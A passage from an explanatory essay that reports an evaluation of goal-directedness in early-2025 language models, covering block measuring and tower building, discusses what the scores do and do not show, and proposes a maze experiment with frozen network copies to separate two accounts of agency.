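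Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and on some tasks the researchers couldn't be sure that either model fell short.

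The scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when that was all they had to do, but were no better than the others when they also had to plan, so they got lower scores for goal-directedness. The models' ranking was roughly the same across all four tasks and largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a 15-block tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the measuring task, but not by enough to close the gap.

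The consistent ranking is decent evidence that the score measures something about the models and not just one task. It is less certain that the score measures willingness. If a model also doesn't try hard on the separate parts, it will seem less able than it is, and its score will be too high. A model that can do each part but can't combine them will seem unwilling. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together, although on three tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also ruled out text length as the cause of the drop in measuring.

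A model might also stop measuring because it is pursuing another goal, such as giving short answers or finishing quickly, which developers may have trained it to do. A low score for building towers therefore doesn't show that it has few goals. The results also describe models from early 2025, which companies have since replaced several times. The researchers left out reasoning models of the time because these often made up the simulation's replies. Finding out how goal-directed current models are would require repeating the tests on them, probably with harder tasks.

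### An experiment to separate two accounts

The disagreement over the frozen policy suggests an experiment. Suppose an experimenter trains a network to find cheese in mazes. The controls are usually normal, but she occasionally swaps left and right for a long run of mazes. After training, she freezes the network and makes two copies. Copy A loses its memory after every move, so it reacts only to the maze in front of it. Copy B remembers earlier moves and mazes. She checks that the two copies behave almost identically when the controls are normal.

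One observer sees only recordings from mazes with normal controls, and compares agent and device descriptions. The recordings of A and B are practically the same, so she has to give both copies the same verdict. She will probably conclude that both are agents, because "it wants the cheese" is much shorter than a description of how they react in every maze. She also has no reason to expect them to behave differently in future.

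The other observer uses the adaptation test, swapping the effects of the left and right actions. Suppose A keeps hitting walls while B recovers after a few mazes. He concludes that only B is an agent, and predicts that B will also cope better than A with other changes to what its actions do.

The experimenter then swaps up and down, which she never did in training. She gives each copy 200 mazes and counts how often it reaches the cheese in the last 100. The first observer expects similar scores, and the second expects B to do much better.

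A will almost certainly do badly, so the result depends on B. If B recovers, the adaptation test has revealed something about the copies that their ordinary behaviour did not. If B fails, it had probably learned only to swap left and right, and passing the test once was a poor guide to what it would do next.

The first observer had less evidence, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with two new observers and give both the recordings in which left and right are swapped. If the new observers predict B's behaviour equally well, the second observer's advantage came from the intervention and not from his definition of an agent.
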